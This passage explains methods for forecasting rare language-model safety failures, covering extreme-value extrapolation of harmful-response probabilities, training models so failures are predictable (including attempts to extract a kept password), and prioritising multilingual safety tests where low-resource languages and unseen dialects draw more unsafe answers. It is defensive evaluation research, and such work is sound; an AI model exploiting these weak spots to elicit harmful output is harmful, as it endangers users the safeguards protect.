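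Canale points out that a fit to small models can also underestimate how fast the total effort needed for safety grows in larger ones. If that effort is the sum of several power laws, the slow-growing ones can dominate in small models and the fast-growing ones in large models. Chance also makes weak spots harder to forecast, since Chang and colleagues found that pretraining runs on identical data lead to different failures.

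### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A different kind of forecast predicts how bad a finished model's worst failures will be when it handles far more requests than anyone could test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model that refuses a request once may still answer it on another try. Each request therefore has a probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour, even if no test answer was harmful.

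The method uses only the test requests with the highest values of *p*. It converts each of these values into a score, −log(−log *p*), and assumes that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a *p* of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 1%. −log *p* has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the score follows a straight line, −log *p* falls by another third with every tenfold increase in requests, to 3.1 and then 2.0. The predicted *p* for the riskiest request is therefore about 5% in 10,000 requests and 13% in 100,000.

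Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests about dangerous substances, mostly using the probability of one harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

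The forecast assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the kinds of requests users will send. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this is false. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast is too low when users send a rare, risky kind of request that the test set lacks. They also tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

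A register missing from the test set causes this problem. If one request in 10,000 is in a certain dialect, a random test set of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none, but a million user requests would contain about 100. When the test set contains none, the line describes how risk grows among requests in other varieties, and extending it gives no information about the dialect, however well it fits.

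Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly divide a large set of requests into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, measure the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and the riskiest attempts to extract it were usually missing from the test set. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

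The method even worked when the test set contained only the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment set contained the others. But the training required examples of those other kinds, so the method doesn't help with a register that nobody thought to collect. A developer who already has examples of a dialect can test it directly.

### Fifteen tests for sixty languages

Even an imperfect forecast can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model supports 60 languages, its safety training is weak in 12 of them, and the developer can test only 15 thoroughly. Testing 15 at random would find three weak languages on average, since 15 × 12/60 = 3. If the developer instead tests the 15 languages with the highest forecast risk and finds nine weak ones, that is three times as many. To find nine on average by random choice, the developer would have to test 45 languages.

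The ranking still misses three weak languages, so 7% of the 45 untested languages are weak, compared with 20% on average if the languages to test were chosen at random. This is an improvement, but it doesn't mean the untested languages can be called safe. The missed languages may also share something the inputs don't capture, such as unusual safety training, in which case the same forecast would miss them again in the next model.

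Random choice is also a weak baseline. It would find nine or more weak languages only about once in 19,000 attempts, so the ranking clearly contains information. But if testing the languages with the least web text would have found seven, the regression added only two, and one model is too little evidence to rule out luck for those two.

A developer could sensibly use a few of the tests on randomly chosen languages lower in the ranking. Suppose the top 12 languages include eight weak ones and the other 48 include four. Three random tests among those 48 would find 0.25 weak languages on average, so the developer finds about 8.25 in total instead of nine. In return, the developer learns something about what the forecast misses, especially after several releases.

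### Forecasting or simply testing

The strongest objection to forecasting is that a developer could test all 60 languages instead. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a two-hour test of Llama-3.1-8B on one laptop, in English and five other languages. On the requests that measured safety, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages. At that pace, testing 60 languages would take about 20 hours, which is probably less time than building a good forecast.

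The objection is right for a first look at a known list of languages. The limit of 15 tests is realistic only if each one includes translation and labelling by native speakers, but there are good reasons to include them. The highest rate in the laptop test, 24% for one set of Yoruba requests, rests on six answers that no Yoruba speaker checked. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that machine-translated Icelandic problems did not give scores equivalent to those from versions checked by native speakers. Human translation isn't always reliable either, as Zhang and colleagues found with the 2023 requests. A sensible compromise would be to run cheap tests in every language, then use the results and the forecast to decide where to pay for native speakers.

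Based on a forecast from data shares, a developer could also start collecting Hausa safety examples during pretraining, before there is a finished model to test.

The case for forecasting is stronger for registers and subjects, because nobody has a complete list of them to test. There are also many combinations to test. Sixty languages, ten subjects, five registers and eight grammatical forms make 24,000. At 20 minutes each, roughly what the laptop test took per language, one computer would need 333 days to test them all. A developer with many computers could manage that, but the list would still leave out any slang that whoever compiled it had never heard of.

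A forecast from data shares has the same gap, because nobody can measure the share of a register they haven't identified. Even for known registers, there are hardly any reliable counts and too few safety results to fit a regression. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and continuing to monitor the riskiest requests after launch. That would bring in the slang and dialects people actually use, though some would reach the model before anyone had tested it on them.
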